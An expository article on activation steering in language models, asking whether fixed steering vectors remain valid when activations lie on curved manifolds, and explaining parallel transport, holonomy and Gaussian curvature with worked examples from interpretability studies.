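# Can steering directions be carried consistently across a curved representation space?

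## Steering a language model and the geometry of its activations

Activation steering changes a neural network's behavior while it runs, without retraining it. An operator picks a place inside the network and adds a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the numbers computed there before the computation continues. The vector might push a language model towards truthful answers or towards refusing a dangerous request. In standard practice, the operator adds the same vector whatever text the model is processing.

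Whether one steering vector works across all of a network's internal states depends on how those states are arranged. If they lie on a curved surface, a direction that works at one point may be wrong at another. For example, two aircraft flying east, one over Quito and one over Singapore, are heading in almost opposite directions when seen from space.

### Activations and steering vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of d numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that turns up in many steering experiments, has 32 layers and d = 4,096. Each layer has two parts: an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both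 add their output to the incoming vector instead of replacing it. If h is the vector entering a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling,

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. (The attention term also depends on the vectors at other positions.) Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, unroll this recursion: at any depth, the vector equals the initial token vector plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs have added up to that point. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation, for present purposes, is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. It is a single point in a d-dimensional vector space, the activation space of that layer.

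The usual recipe for a steering vector is a difference in means. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, illustrate it with code safety. One writes a set of prompts that show the wanted behaviour and a set that do not, runs both through the model, and records the activation at a chosen layer for each prompt. Then

v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

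and during use each activation h at that layer becomes h + αv, where the number α sets the strength.

Methods differ mostly in how they collect the examples and where they apply the resulting vector. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Activation Addition takes the difference between the activations of two prompts and adds it at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages this difference over many pairs, using the activation at the last token, and adds the vector at every position during generation. Inference-Time Intervention does something similar inside individual attention heads to increase truthfulness. All three methods use the same vector regardless of h.

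Subtraction cancels what the two sets of examples share and keeps everything else. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes that the sets often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the target concept, so v may carry those differences too. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, for a simplified transformer, that as the steering strength α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, with tokens belonging to the target concept peaking later than the rest. They checked their predictions on eleven language models. The position of the peak varies with the context, so the best length for a steering vector changes from one activation to another, even if its direction stays fixed.

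### The assumption behind a single vector

The standard justification for steering is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its modern form to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which proposed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. On this view, adding a feature's direction to an activation strengthens the feature, and projecting the activation onto that direction measures how much of the feature is already present.

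The hypothesis has a strong version, which covers all features, and a weak version, which covers some. Known counterexamples disprove the strong version, and Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a "useful approximation". Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in a counterexample. They want each claim to be about one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs. The inputs matter a good deal for steering because they determine the region of activation space in which v was fitted.

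Using one fixed v also assumes that the same d coordinates represent the same change at every point. Researchers made this assumption explicitly in early work on word vectors. They expected the vector from "woman" to "man" to roughly equal the vector from "queen" to "king", so that an offset measured at one pair of words could be reused at another. Analogy tests check this assumption, with mixed results. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on analogy questions in early tests but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark.

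*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a paper about image generators, models a concept as a path γ(z) through activation space, where z is the concept's strength. Raising the strength by α requires adding γ(z + α) − γ(z) to the activation. If the path is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, this difference is αw for every starting point, but if the path bends, the difference depends on the starting point. A steering field is a rule that gives a direction at every point. A fixed steering vector is the special case in which the field is constant.

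Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, raise a related concern about layers. Even when two places in a network have the same number of coordinates, those coordinates may not mean the same thing in both, so carrying a direction from one to the other requires an explicit map. If a single layer's activations lie on a curved surface, this caution also applies to two points within that layer.

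### Curved spaces, on a globe

In differential geometry, a manifold is a space that may be curved but looks like ordinary flat space in a small neighbourhood of every point. This definition comes from *Introduction to Geometric Learning in Python with Geomstats* (Miolane, Guigui and colleagues, 2020), a guide to a software library for data on such spaces. The earth's surface, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold inside three-dimensional space. Similarly, a model's activation manifold is a smooth surface of fairly low dimension inside an activation space of thousands of dimensions, and the activations are supposed to lie on or near it.

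The directions in which one can travel along the ground from a point on the globe form a plane that touches the globe at that point, called the tangent space. Each point has its own tangent space, so a vector that keeps the same coordinates in the surrounding space can point in a very different direction relative to the ground at another point. Suppose the origin is at the centre of the earth, and the three axes pass through the equator at longitude 0°, the equator at 90° east, and the north pole. On the equator at longitude 0°, the vector (0, 1, 0) points due east. At 90° east it points straight up, and at 180° it points due west.

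A metric is a rule giving lengths and angles of tangent vectors at each point. It also gives the length of any path: divide the path into tiny steps, measure each step with the metric that holds at that point, and add up. A geodesic is the straightest path on the manifold, and over short distances the shortest. On the globe, geodesics are arcs of great circles. The metric is a choice, though. Miolane and colleagues note that a different metric on the same sphere changes the distances, so that it could behave like an ellipsoid. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, apply the idea to activation space. They write the metric at a point h as a matrix G(h) and the length of a path π(t) as

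∫ √( π̇ᵀ G(π) π̇ ) dt

where π̇ is the velocity along the path. Ordinary steering corresponds to setting G to the identity matrix everywhere, which makes every geodesic a straight line.

Two operations take over from addition and subtraction. The exponential map starts from a point x and a tangent vector v at x, follows the geodesic that sets off along v for a distance equal to the length of v, and returns the endpoint. The logarithm map goes the other way: from two points x and y, it returns the tangent vector at x that leads to y. On a sphere of radius 1 both have short formulas, which *Riemannian Consistency Model* (2025) gives in an equivalent form:

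Exp(x, v) = cos(‖v‖) x + sin(‖v‖) v/‖v‖

Log(x, y) = (θ / sin θ) (y − x cos θ)

where θ is the angle between x and y. The logarithm is reliable only for points that are close enough together. Every meridian from the north pole leads to the south pole, so at that distance no single tangent vector is the right one.

*Riemannian MeanFlow for One-Step Generation on Manifolds* (2026) notes that in flat space the exponential map is x + v, the logarithm map is y − x, and a vector carried from one point to another keeps its coordinates. Ordinary steering uses these operations. The difference in means is a flat logarithm from one mean to the other, and h + αv is a flat exponential. The standard method therefore follows the geometry of a flat space, but on a curved one both steps can go wrong. Miolane and colleagues show that the ordinary average of two points on a sphere falls inside the sphere, and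 that adding a tangent vector to a point on the sphere gives a point outside it.

### Seven weekdays on a circle

Language models arrange some concepts along curves. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in calendar order around a circle (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). An idealised circle shows how large the error can get when the same steering vector is used at every point.

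If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0°, neighbouring days are 360/7 = 51.4° apart. Monday is at (1, 0) and Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), so the "next day" vector at Monday is the difference, (−0.38, 0.78). Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday is at (−0.90, −0.43), so the "next day" vector at Thursday is (0, −0.87). Both vectors have length 0.87. The cosine of the angle between them is −0.90, where 1 means identical directions and −1 means opposite ones. In Llama 3.1 8B the days are less evenly spaced. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports gaps from 44.3° to 59.8°, and also finds that the model treats the days more like seven separate states than like a continuous ring.

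| Starting day | Turn of the "next day" direction since Monday | Cosine with Monday's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 |

Adding the vector fitted at Monday to the activation for Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22). This moves the activation off the manifold, to 1.76 times the circle's radius, and backwards in the week, towards Wednesday.

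The method still fails when the data are pooled. If all seven days are the examples without the behaviour, and the seven days that follow them are the examples with it, both sets have their mean at the centre of the circle. The difference in means is therefore exactly zero, even though "next day" is a definite change at every point.

The circle of days lies in a flat plane, and Engels and colleagues count such features as linear in the sense that they occupy a low-dimensional linear subspace. Rotating the plane by 51.4°, which is a linear operation, moves each day to the next. Adding one constant vector cannot do this, even though the space is flat.

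### Which direction corresponds to which

Suppose a steering direction u works at a point x on the activation manifold. The general problem is to find the corresponding direction at another point y, and to determine whether it depends on the route taken from x to y.

Steering with a fixed vector keeps the coordinates of u the same at every point. This takes no extra computation and is correct if the space is flat. On the weekday circle, it gives the cosine of −0.90.

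One can also ignore u and estimate a new direction at y, by collecting examples near y with and without the behaviour and taking their difference in means. This requires no theory of curvature, but it does require labelled examples in every region where the model will be steered. It also makes the confounds that *AutoLexSteer* describes harder to manage. If the estimates at x and y disagree, the right direction may have turned between the two points, or the two batches of prompts may merely differ in length or format. The only link between the two estimates is the label that the experimenter gave to both.

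The remaining candidate is parallel transport, which carries u along a path from x to y and turns it only as much as the manifold requires. It needs no labels at y, but it does need an estimate of the manifold, a path, and a rule for comparing neighbouring tangent spaces. It works perfectly on the weekday circle. The logarithm map at Monday gives a tangent vector of length 0.90 that leads to Tuesday, transport to Thursday rotates this vector by 154.3°, and the exponential map at Thursday then lands on Friday. Transport back through Sunday gives the same vector. But a circle is an easy case, because a curve has only two directions at each point, and transport only has to keep forwards distinct from backwards. On a manifold with two or more dimensions, a vector can turn within the tangent space, and transport along two routes between the same points can give different results. Holonomy measures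 this difference.

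## Evidence that the useful direction changes from place to place

If a model's activations for the days of the week lie on a ring, a straight path from one day to another passes through the middle, where the model's own activations rarely fall. Several recent studies tested such paths in real networks. The evidence that the useful direction changes from place to place is strong for calendar terms, numbers and other concepts with a known order, but much weaker for behaviours such as power-seeking, which are closer to what people usually want to steer.

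### Straight and curved paths between the same two points

Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They used 49 questions about weekdays, 84 about months, 48 about letters of the alphabet and 909 about people's ages. For each question, they recorded the layer 28 activation at the last token and the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. They combined the probability of everything else into one extra category.

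To then fit a curve to the activations, they first reduced each activation to 64 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They averaged the activations of all questions with the same answer, which gives seven averages for the weekdays, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. The curve is a closed loop for weekdays and months, and has two ends for letters and ages.

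They fitted a second curve to the output probabilities, after replacing each probability with its square root. Probabilities add up to 1, so the vector of square roots always has length 1, and every possible output becomes a point on a sphere. The distance between two outputs p and q is then the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

The steering test compared two paths from the average activation for one answer to the average for another, a straight line and the curve, each taken in 50 steps. At each step, the intermediate point replaced the model's own activation on 16 different prompts. Along the curve, probability passed through neighbouring days in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-neighbouring days, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single day.

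The idealised weekday circle suggests why. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 radii from the centre and between 0.81 and 1.22 radii from each of the seven days, so it isn't much closer to some days than to others. The midpoint of the arc is 0.45 radii from both Tuesday and Wednesday but 2 radii from Saturday.

The researchers measured how far each output p was from the nearest point q on the output curve, using −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when the two are identical. They added up these distances over each path, and the totals for the straight paths were 2.6 to 3 times as large.

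They also ran the test in reverse, fixing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The search started from the straight line and worked within the first 32 PCA components. It did not use the activation curve, but still moved towards it. An R² of 1 would mean that the path it found lay exactly on the activation curve.

| Task | Correlation with distances between outputs (curve / straight line) | Departure from natural outputs (curve / straight line) | R² with the activation curve (path found / straight line) |
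|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

I​n my view of these numbers the reverse test counts for more, because the steering test changed two things at once.

The researchers replaced the whole activation on the straight path, but on the curve they replaced only the 64 PCA components and kept the rest of each prompt's own activation. Some of the damage on the straight path may therefore come from discarding information about the prompt. The reverse test avoids this problem because its straight line lies within the same 64 components. For months, letters and ages, the search included a small penalty for activations whose length differed from those at the two ends, which could have pushed the path outwards.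 The weekday search had no such penalty and still scored 0.77.

The straight paths are already more flexible than ordinary steering, since each pair of answers gets its own difference vector. They end in the right place but go wrong along the way, which matters most to someone who wants to shift a concept partway. For the weekdays, the curve between neighbouring averages is partly a guess, since Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim found that the same model represents the days more like seven separate states than like a ring. The age curve involves less guesswork because it runs through 91 averages.

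### Surfaces and a video model

Each of these curves is one-dimensional. To get a two-dimensional surface, Wurgaft and colleagues used an artificial task. They assigned unrelated words such as "film" and "rain" to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a 2,048-word random walk over the grid. The model infers from the prompt alone which words are neighbours, and its activations come to form a sheet with the layout of the grid.

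The researchers fitted a smooth surface to this sheet, using each word's known row and column as its coordinates. Steering along one coordinate moved the model's predictions smoothly in that direction and left the other coordinate almost unchanged. Straight paths again produced jumps. Distances along the surface correlated at 0.99 with distances between outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. A 9 × 9 cylinder gave similar results, with correlations of 0.99 along the surface and 0.81 for straight lines.

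Representations of weekdays can also form a surface. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B about increments of up to 20 days, which make the model less certain of the answer. The activations in layer 70 formed a series of circles, one for each range of increments, arranged roughly like a cylinder. Steering around a circle changed the day in the right order, and the uncertainty of the output depended on the circle.

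Their last experiment used a small network they had trained to predict the next frame of a video in which a car tries to climb out of a valley. The activations for different car positions lie on a closed curve. When they steered along the straight line between two positions, the predicted frames showed a blurred or ambiguous car that then jumped suddenly to the endpoint. When they steered along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill.

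Distances along this curve correlated at 0.996 with distances between outputs, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But the researchers calculated these outputs, which were probabilities, from the distance between an activation and the average activation for each position. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the calculation itself, which makes the frames better evidence.

### Changing the mean without changing the spread

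Steering along a fixed direction can also change the target property correctly while disturbing another. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found a clear case in Llama-3.2-1B, described in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After about 100 numbers, the model's prediction for the next number closely matches the distribution that generated the list, so one can read both μ and σ from its output.

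With σ held at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 lie along a curve. The researchers took last-layer activations from lists with a mean of 300 and tried to move the prediction to a mean of 500. Ordinary steering, which added half the difference between the average activations at 700 and at 300, moved the mean but made the distribution much wider. Following a smooth curve through the averages for the intermediate means kept σ close to 100.

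Linear probes, which are classifiers that detect a property of an activation along a single direction, also worked only locally. A probe that could tell a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 transferred only to nearby means, and its accuracy fell with distance. Steering along the difference between two probe directions also widened the distribution. Letting the probe direction vary with the mean μ kept the width steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

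The model also produces wide distributions like those on the straight path without steering. When a list switches abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predicted mean adjusts quickly, but its predicted spread (σ) first grows and takes about 300 tokens to settle. The straight path is wrong if the operator wants σ to stay fixed. The correct direction therefore depends on both the starting point and what the operator wants to preserve.

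Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the effects of μ and σ simply add up:

c(μ, σ) ≈ c(μ₀, σ₀) + u(μ) + v(σ)

The direction that raises the mean seems to depend on the standard deviation as well. The formula c(μ, σ) = u(μ) + v(σ) treats the average activation c as the sum of separate contributions from the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. If it held, the direction that raises the mean would be u′(μ), the same for every σ, but the averages it predicted did not match the real ones.

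A flat sheet of paper described in polar coordinates also fails this test, because the point (r cos θ, r sin θ) can't be written as a function of r plus a function of θ. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that the surface is intrinsically curved.

### Behaviours with no known order

Researchers can use the order of days and numbers to draw the curve. Behaviours such as power-seeking and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) have no such order, and the evidence about them is less direct.

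Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat at layer 13, each with its own set of two-choice questions. Braun made each steering vector by Contrastive Activation Addition from 250 training questions. Each question gave a pair of activations, one with the wanted answer and one with the unwanted answer. To measure how well the training examples agreed, Braun computed the cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector.

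Behaviours with higher agreement were easier to steer. Steering had larger effects on them and made the wanted answer less likely on fewer test questions. Overall, steering had this unwanted effect on about a third of test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. For the six behaviours hardest to steer, the training differences pointed in widely scattered directions, some at right angles to the steering vector.

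Braun concludes that a single vector is too simple for these behaviours. Low agreement could come from a direction that turns smoothly across activation space, from random noise, or from a set of questions that mixes several behaviours. Telling these apart requires checking whether nearby activations have similar differences, which an average over all the pairs cannot show.

Another of Braun's experiments makes differences between steering vectors harder to interpret. Braun wrote the training prompts in seven ways, four of which ended with the answer already filled in. For the same behaviour, vectors from these four kinds of prompt had cosines as low as 0.25 with each other, yet vectors from all seven kinds performed about equally well on the same test questions. If quite different vectors can work in one place, a low cosine between vectors from two places is weak evidence that the useful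 direction differs between them.

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) clustered the layer 10 activations of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for answers that lacked corrigibility, then fitted a separate steering vector to each cluster. Measured by cosine similarity, these vectors differed substantially from the one fitted to all the data, and they fell into distinct groups.

The answer letters could produce the same pattern. The researchers shuffled the options, so the corrigible answer was sometimes A and sometimes B. If the clusters follow the letters, one cluster's vector includes a change from A to B and another's a change from B to A, and these changes cancel in the overall average. The clusters were clearer for the four multiple-choice behaviours than for four traits of open-ended text, such as humour, which would fit this explanation.

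They also tried to measure curvature for four behaviours. They trained variational autoencoders, which compress each activation into a short code and then reconstruct it. For 500 random pairs of activations, they divided the length of the shortest path, measured in activation space, by the straight-line distance between the two codes. They expected a ratio of 1 in flat space, but many pairs had ratios well above 1, and the distribution of ratios differed between behaviours.

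These ratios don't establish curvature, because the two lengths are on different scales. Suppose the reconstruction is f(z) = 3Az, where A preserves lengths. The result is flat, but every path is three times as long in activation space as in the codes, so every ratio is 3. A flat reconstruction that stretches some directions more than others would also give different ratios for different pairs.

### Gains and losses from curved steering

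To steer a model, Raval and colleagues convert each activation into 20 new coordinates with kernel PCA, a version of PCA that can follow curved patterns. They add a fixed vector in these coordinates and convert the result back, so the change in the original activation depends on the starting point. They compared this method with ordinary linear steering in two small models.

| Target | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (linear / curved) | Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct (linear / curved) |
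|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 / 47 | 2.9 / 14.9 |
| Self-awareness | 14 / 24 | 0.6 / 25.4 |
| Corrigibility | 21 / 17 | 2.1 / 93.4 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 / 28 | 2.3 / 6.7 |
| Sadness | 15.4 / 19.5 | 85 / 100 |
| Humour | 54.9 / 28.2 | 85 / 75 |
| Excitement | 41.4 / 37.9 | 90 / 90 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 / 26.1 | 61 / 100 |

The first four rows give the increase in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points. The others give the increase in a score out of 100 given by a language model judge. Curved steering did better than linear steering in ten of the sixteen comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. The clearest sign that directions differ between regions is the cluster analysis described above, but it used corrigibility in the Llama model, where curved steering did slightly worse.

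An artificial test shows the role of curvature more clearly. The researchers placed two groups of points on a sphere, embedded it in 512 dimensions and varied its radius. On large spheres, which are nearly flat, linear and curved steering performed about equally. On small ones, linear steering pushed the points far off the surface, while curved steering kept them closer to it.

There is a good case that one vector is often enough. In Braun's experiments, all seven kinds of training prompt gave vectors with a positive average effect, and for the six most steerable behaviours only 9.5% to 22.5% of test questions moved the wrong way, depending on the kind of prompt. A vector also stays mostly aligned with the right direction when that direction turns moderately. After a 20° turn, the cosine between them is still 0.94, although the old vector's sideways component is 34% of its length. Wurgaft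 and colleagues chose concepts whose structure they already knew and left refusal, sycophancy and persuasion to future work.

### Changes in norm

Linear steering can also fail because it changes an activation's norm, meaning its length. Adding αv to h gives

‖h + αv‖² = ‖h‖² + 2α h·v + α²‖v‖²

so a strong intervention usually produces an unusually long activation as well as turning it. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates these two effects in seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

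Linear probes for concepts such as sentiment and toxicity worked almost as well on activations rescaled to the same norm. Probes that used only the norm performed close to chance. Concept information is therefore mostly in the angle, which supports methods that rotate an activation and keep its norm fixed. But the original activations do not lie on a sphere. In the middle layers of the Llama and Qwen models, the standard deviation of the norm was typically 10% to 15% of its mean, and the Gemma models were further from spherical.

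The norm also affected the quality of the text. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* compared methods that turned an activation to the same angle but gave it different norms. Keeping the norm fixed gave better control of the concept when steering was weak. When steering was strong, it made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and increasing the norm by 20% worked better. The paper concludes that methods with similar effects on a concept can behave differently because they change the norm differently.

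Differences in norm weaken the case for curvature in some experiments more than in others. Curved steering in *Curveball Steering* changes both the size and the direction of the step from one activation to the next, so better control of the norm may explain part of its advantage. A fair test would compare it with linear steering rescaled to the same norm. The norm can hardly be the cause of the wider distribution in Sarfati and colleagues' number experiment. They intervened at the last layer, and the model rescales that layer's activation to a standard size before it computes the output, so the wider distribution must come from a change in direction.

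### Bending in the surrounding space

Most of the curves and surfaces in these experiments have very few intrinsic dimensions, so a few coordinates are enough to specify a position on them.

| Fitted object | Study | Intrinsic dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, months, letters, ages | Wurgaft and colleagues | 1 each |
| Car position in the video model | Wurgaft and colleagues | 1 |
| Word grid and word cylinder | Wurgaft and colleagues | 2 each |
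| Mean of the numbers, with fixed spread | Sarfati and colleagues | 1 |
| Mean and spread together | Sarfati and colleagues | 2 |
| Behaviours and text traits | Raval and colleagues | 20 coordinates, set in advance |

A curve can be straightened like a piece of string, without changing any distance along it, so it can have extrinsic curvature (bending within the surrounding space) but no intrinsic curvature. The results for weekdays, months, letters, ages, car positions and the mean of a list of numbers all show this kind of bending. It is enough to make a fixed steering vector fail but, as on the weekday circle, it cannot make the transported direction depend on the route.

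The two-dimensional surfaces could show such an effect. The sheet for the word grid is roughly half a sphere, which cannot be flattened without stretching, but a perfect cylinder unrolls flat. Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances and steered along both surfaces, but these tests do not measure intrinsic curvature.

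## Parallel transport, curvature and holonomy

One way to measure intrinsic curvature is to carry a vector around a closed loop without turning it. If the vector comes back pointing in a different direction, either the surface is curved somewhere inside the loop or the loop goes around a hole or a sharp tip. The test needs a rule for what "without turning it" means. The same rule gives a possible answer to the steering question, because it matches each direction at x with one direction at y.

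### Connections

*Mathematics of Spacetime* (Barzen and Leymann, 2026) first builds such a rule for a manifold inside a flat surrounding space. A field Y assigns a tangent vector to every point of the manifold. Its derivative in a direction v, taken coordinate by coordinate, usually has a part that points off the manifold. Projecting the derivative at right angles onto the tangent space removes that part and leaves ∇ᵥY, the change in Y as seen from within the manifold.

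On the weekday circle, let Y be the unit tangent vector pointing forwards through the week. Its derivative along the circle points towards the centre, so the derivative's projection onto the tangent line is zero and Y counts as constant. Parallel transport therefore carries "forwards" at Monday to "forwards" at Thursday, although the cosine between the two vectors in activation space is −0.90.

A connection is any rule ∇ that shares three algebraic properties with this projected derivative. It is linear in v, it is linear in Y for constant multiples, and for any function f it obeys the product rule

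∇ᵥ(fY) = (vf) Y + f ∇ᵥY

where vf is the derivative of f in the direction v. None of these properties requires a surrounding space. On a manifold with n coordinates, a connection comes down to n³ functions, the Christoffel symbols Γᵏᵢⱼ. They record how much the k-th coordinate direction contributes to the change in the j-th when one moves along the i-th. Any smooth choice of these functions gives a connection, so every manifold has infinitely many.

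A metric singles one of them out. The Levi-Civita connection is the only one that keeps lengths and angles fixed during transport and is also symmetric, meaning that Γᵏᵢⱼ = Γᵏⱼᵢ. Geometrically, symmetry means that tiny parallelograms built from transported vectors close up. If gᵢⱼ are the entries of the metric matrix and gᵏˡ those of its inverse, then

Γᵏᵢⱼ = ½ Σₗ gᵏˡ (∂ᵢgₗⱼ + ∂ⱼgᵢₗ − ∂ₗgᵢⱼ)

For a manifold that takes its lengths from the surrounding space, this connection is again the projected derivative. In flat activation space with the identity matrix as metric, every derivative in the formula is zero, so transport reduces to ordinary steering. A different metric generally gives a different connection, and some connections satisfy only one of the two conditions.

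### The transport equation

Let γ(t) be a path and V(t) a tangent vector at each point of it. V is parallel along γ if its derivative along the path, as the connection measures it, is zero throughout. In coordinates this is

dVᵏ/dt + Σᵢⱼ Γᵏᵢⱼ (dγⁱ/dt) Vʲ = 0

for each k. The equation is linear and has exactly one solution for each starting vector, so a path from x to y gives a linear map P from the tangent space at x to the tangent space at y. With the Levi-Civita connection, P preserves lengths and angles. Guigui and Pennec (2020), in *Numerical Accuracy of Ladder Schemes for Parallel Transport on Manifolds*, note that the result depends in general on the path, and that there is usually no closed formula for it.

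A sphere is simple enough to solve by hand. Let θ be the angle from the north pole and ρ the longitude. Barzen and Leymann's calculation leaves two distinct non-zero symbols, Γᶿᵨᵨ = −sin θ cos θ and Γᵖᶿᵨ = cot θ (the upper index in the second is ρ), and neither depends on the sphere's radius. If a vector has a southward part a and an eastward part b, carrying it east along a circle of latitude changes them by

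da/dρ = b cos θ

db/dρ = −a cos θ

These equations describe a clockwise rotation relative to the compass, totalling 360° × cos θ over a full circuit. The swing of Foucault's pendulum rotates the same way, because no force turns it about the vertical. *From Foucault's Pendulum to the Gauss-Bonnet Theorem* (Stoytchev, 2017) gives a rotation of 271.1° clockwise in Paris per rotation of the earth. At the equator, cos θ is zero and the swing keeps its compass direction.

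On a surface in ordinary space, a transported vector keeps its length, and at each moment it changes only along the surface normal, as *The total intrinsic curvature of curves in Riemannian surfaces* (2019) recalls. To approximate this numerically, one can take a short step along the path with the vector's coordinates fixed, project the vector onto the tangent space at the new point, restore its length, and repeat.

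Suppose a vector on the equator points north-east and moves east along the equator, a quarter of the way round the globe. It should still point north-east when it arrives. With steps of 10°, each projection onto the tangent plane multiplies the eastward part by cos 10° and leaves the northward part unchanged, so after nine steps the vector points 3.9° too far north. Steps of 1° reduce the error to 0.39°.

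*Approximating the parallel transport of an induced connection* (Harland, 2022) proves that the error of repeated projection shrinks in proportion to the step size. In a test where a two-dimensional complex space turns inside a four-dimensional one, the error fell from 0.356 with 6 steps to 0.027 with 96. Averaging each projection with the inverse of the projection in the opposite direction reduced the error at 96 steps to 0.0005. Other numerical methods build ladders of small geodesic parallelograms.

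### A triangle with three right angles

A vector transported along a geodesic on a surface keeps a constant angle to the path. This rule is all we need to follow a vector around a triangle on the globe with corners on the equator at longitudes 0° and 90° east and at the north pole. All three sides are geodesics and all three angles are right angles. The coordinates are the same as before, with the origin at the centre of the earth.

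| Leg | Heading | Vector at the start | Vector at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the equator to 90° east | East | East, (0, 1, 0) | East, (−1, 0, 0) |
| Up to the north pole | North | East, (−1, 0, 0) | To the right of the path, (−1, 0, 0) |
| Down the 0° meridian | South | Directly backwards, (−1, 0, 0) | North, (0, 0, 1) |

The vector left pointing east and returned pointing north, a turn of 90°, although it never turned relative to the ground along the way.

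The same journey shows that the result depends on the route. The vector reaches the pole as (0, 1, 0) if it is carried straight up the 0° meridian, but as (−1, 0, 0) if it is carried by way of 90° east. If these were steering directions, the two routes would produce perpendicular interventions at the same activation, with no basis for choosing one over the other as the original direction.

### Curvature inside the loop

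On any surface, the angle through which a loop turns a vector equals the total curvature that the loop encloses:

angle = ∬ K dA

This holds for a loop that does not cross itself and can shrink to a point on the surface. K is the Gaussian curvature. At a point on a surface in ordinary space, it is the product of the greatest and least bending. These have opposite signs if the surface bends in opposite directions, as a saddle does. On a sphere of radius R, K is 1/R². The triangle covers an eighth of the sphere, an area of πR²/2, so the angle is π/2, or 90°.

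Stoytchev explains the law first for a circle of latitude φ. Two surfaces that touch along a curve have the same tangent planes there, so transport along the curve is the same on both. A cone touches the globe along the circle. Cutting the cone from rim to tip and laying it flat gives a disc with a missing sector of 360° × (1 − sin φ). A vector carried along the flattened rim keeps its direction on the flat surface, so when the cut edges are rejoined, it has turned by the missing angle. The cap of the globe above the circle has area 2π(1 − sin φ)R², and dividing this by R² gives the same angle in radians. For Paris, the vector turns 88.9° anticlockwise, which leaves it in the same final direction as the pendulum's 271.1° clockwise turn.

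To extend this to other surfaces, Stoytchev maps each point on the surface to the point on a unit sphere whose outward direction matches the surface normal. Transport around a loop on the surface turns a vector by the same angle as transport around the loop's image on the sphere. The Gaussian curvature K is the factor by which the map scales small areas.

Gauss proved that K depends only on distances within the surface, so it measures intrinsic curvature, although we can also calculate it from how the surface bends in the surrounding space. A cylinder of radius r has bending 1/r around its axis and 0 along it. K is the product of the two, which is zero, so the cylinder's bending is purely extrinsic.

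Comparing a vector's start and end directions gives its rotation angle only up to whole turns. On a perfect half-sphere, transport around the rim turns a vector by exactly 360°, so it comes back unchanged. A loop at latitude 30° encloses half that area and reverses the vector. The sheet of words that Wurgaft and colleagues found is roughly half a sphere, so testing it only around its edge could miss its curvature almost completely, and testing smaller loops is safer.

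In more than two dimensions, the Riemann curvature tensor R describes the curvature at a point, because a single number is no longer enough. Carrying a vector Z around a tiny parallelogram with sides εX and δY changes it by about εδ R(X, Y)Z, with a sign that depends on the direction of travel. The tensor depends on the metric and its first and second derivatives.

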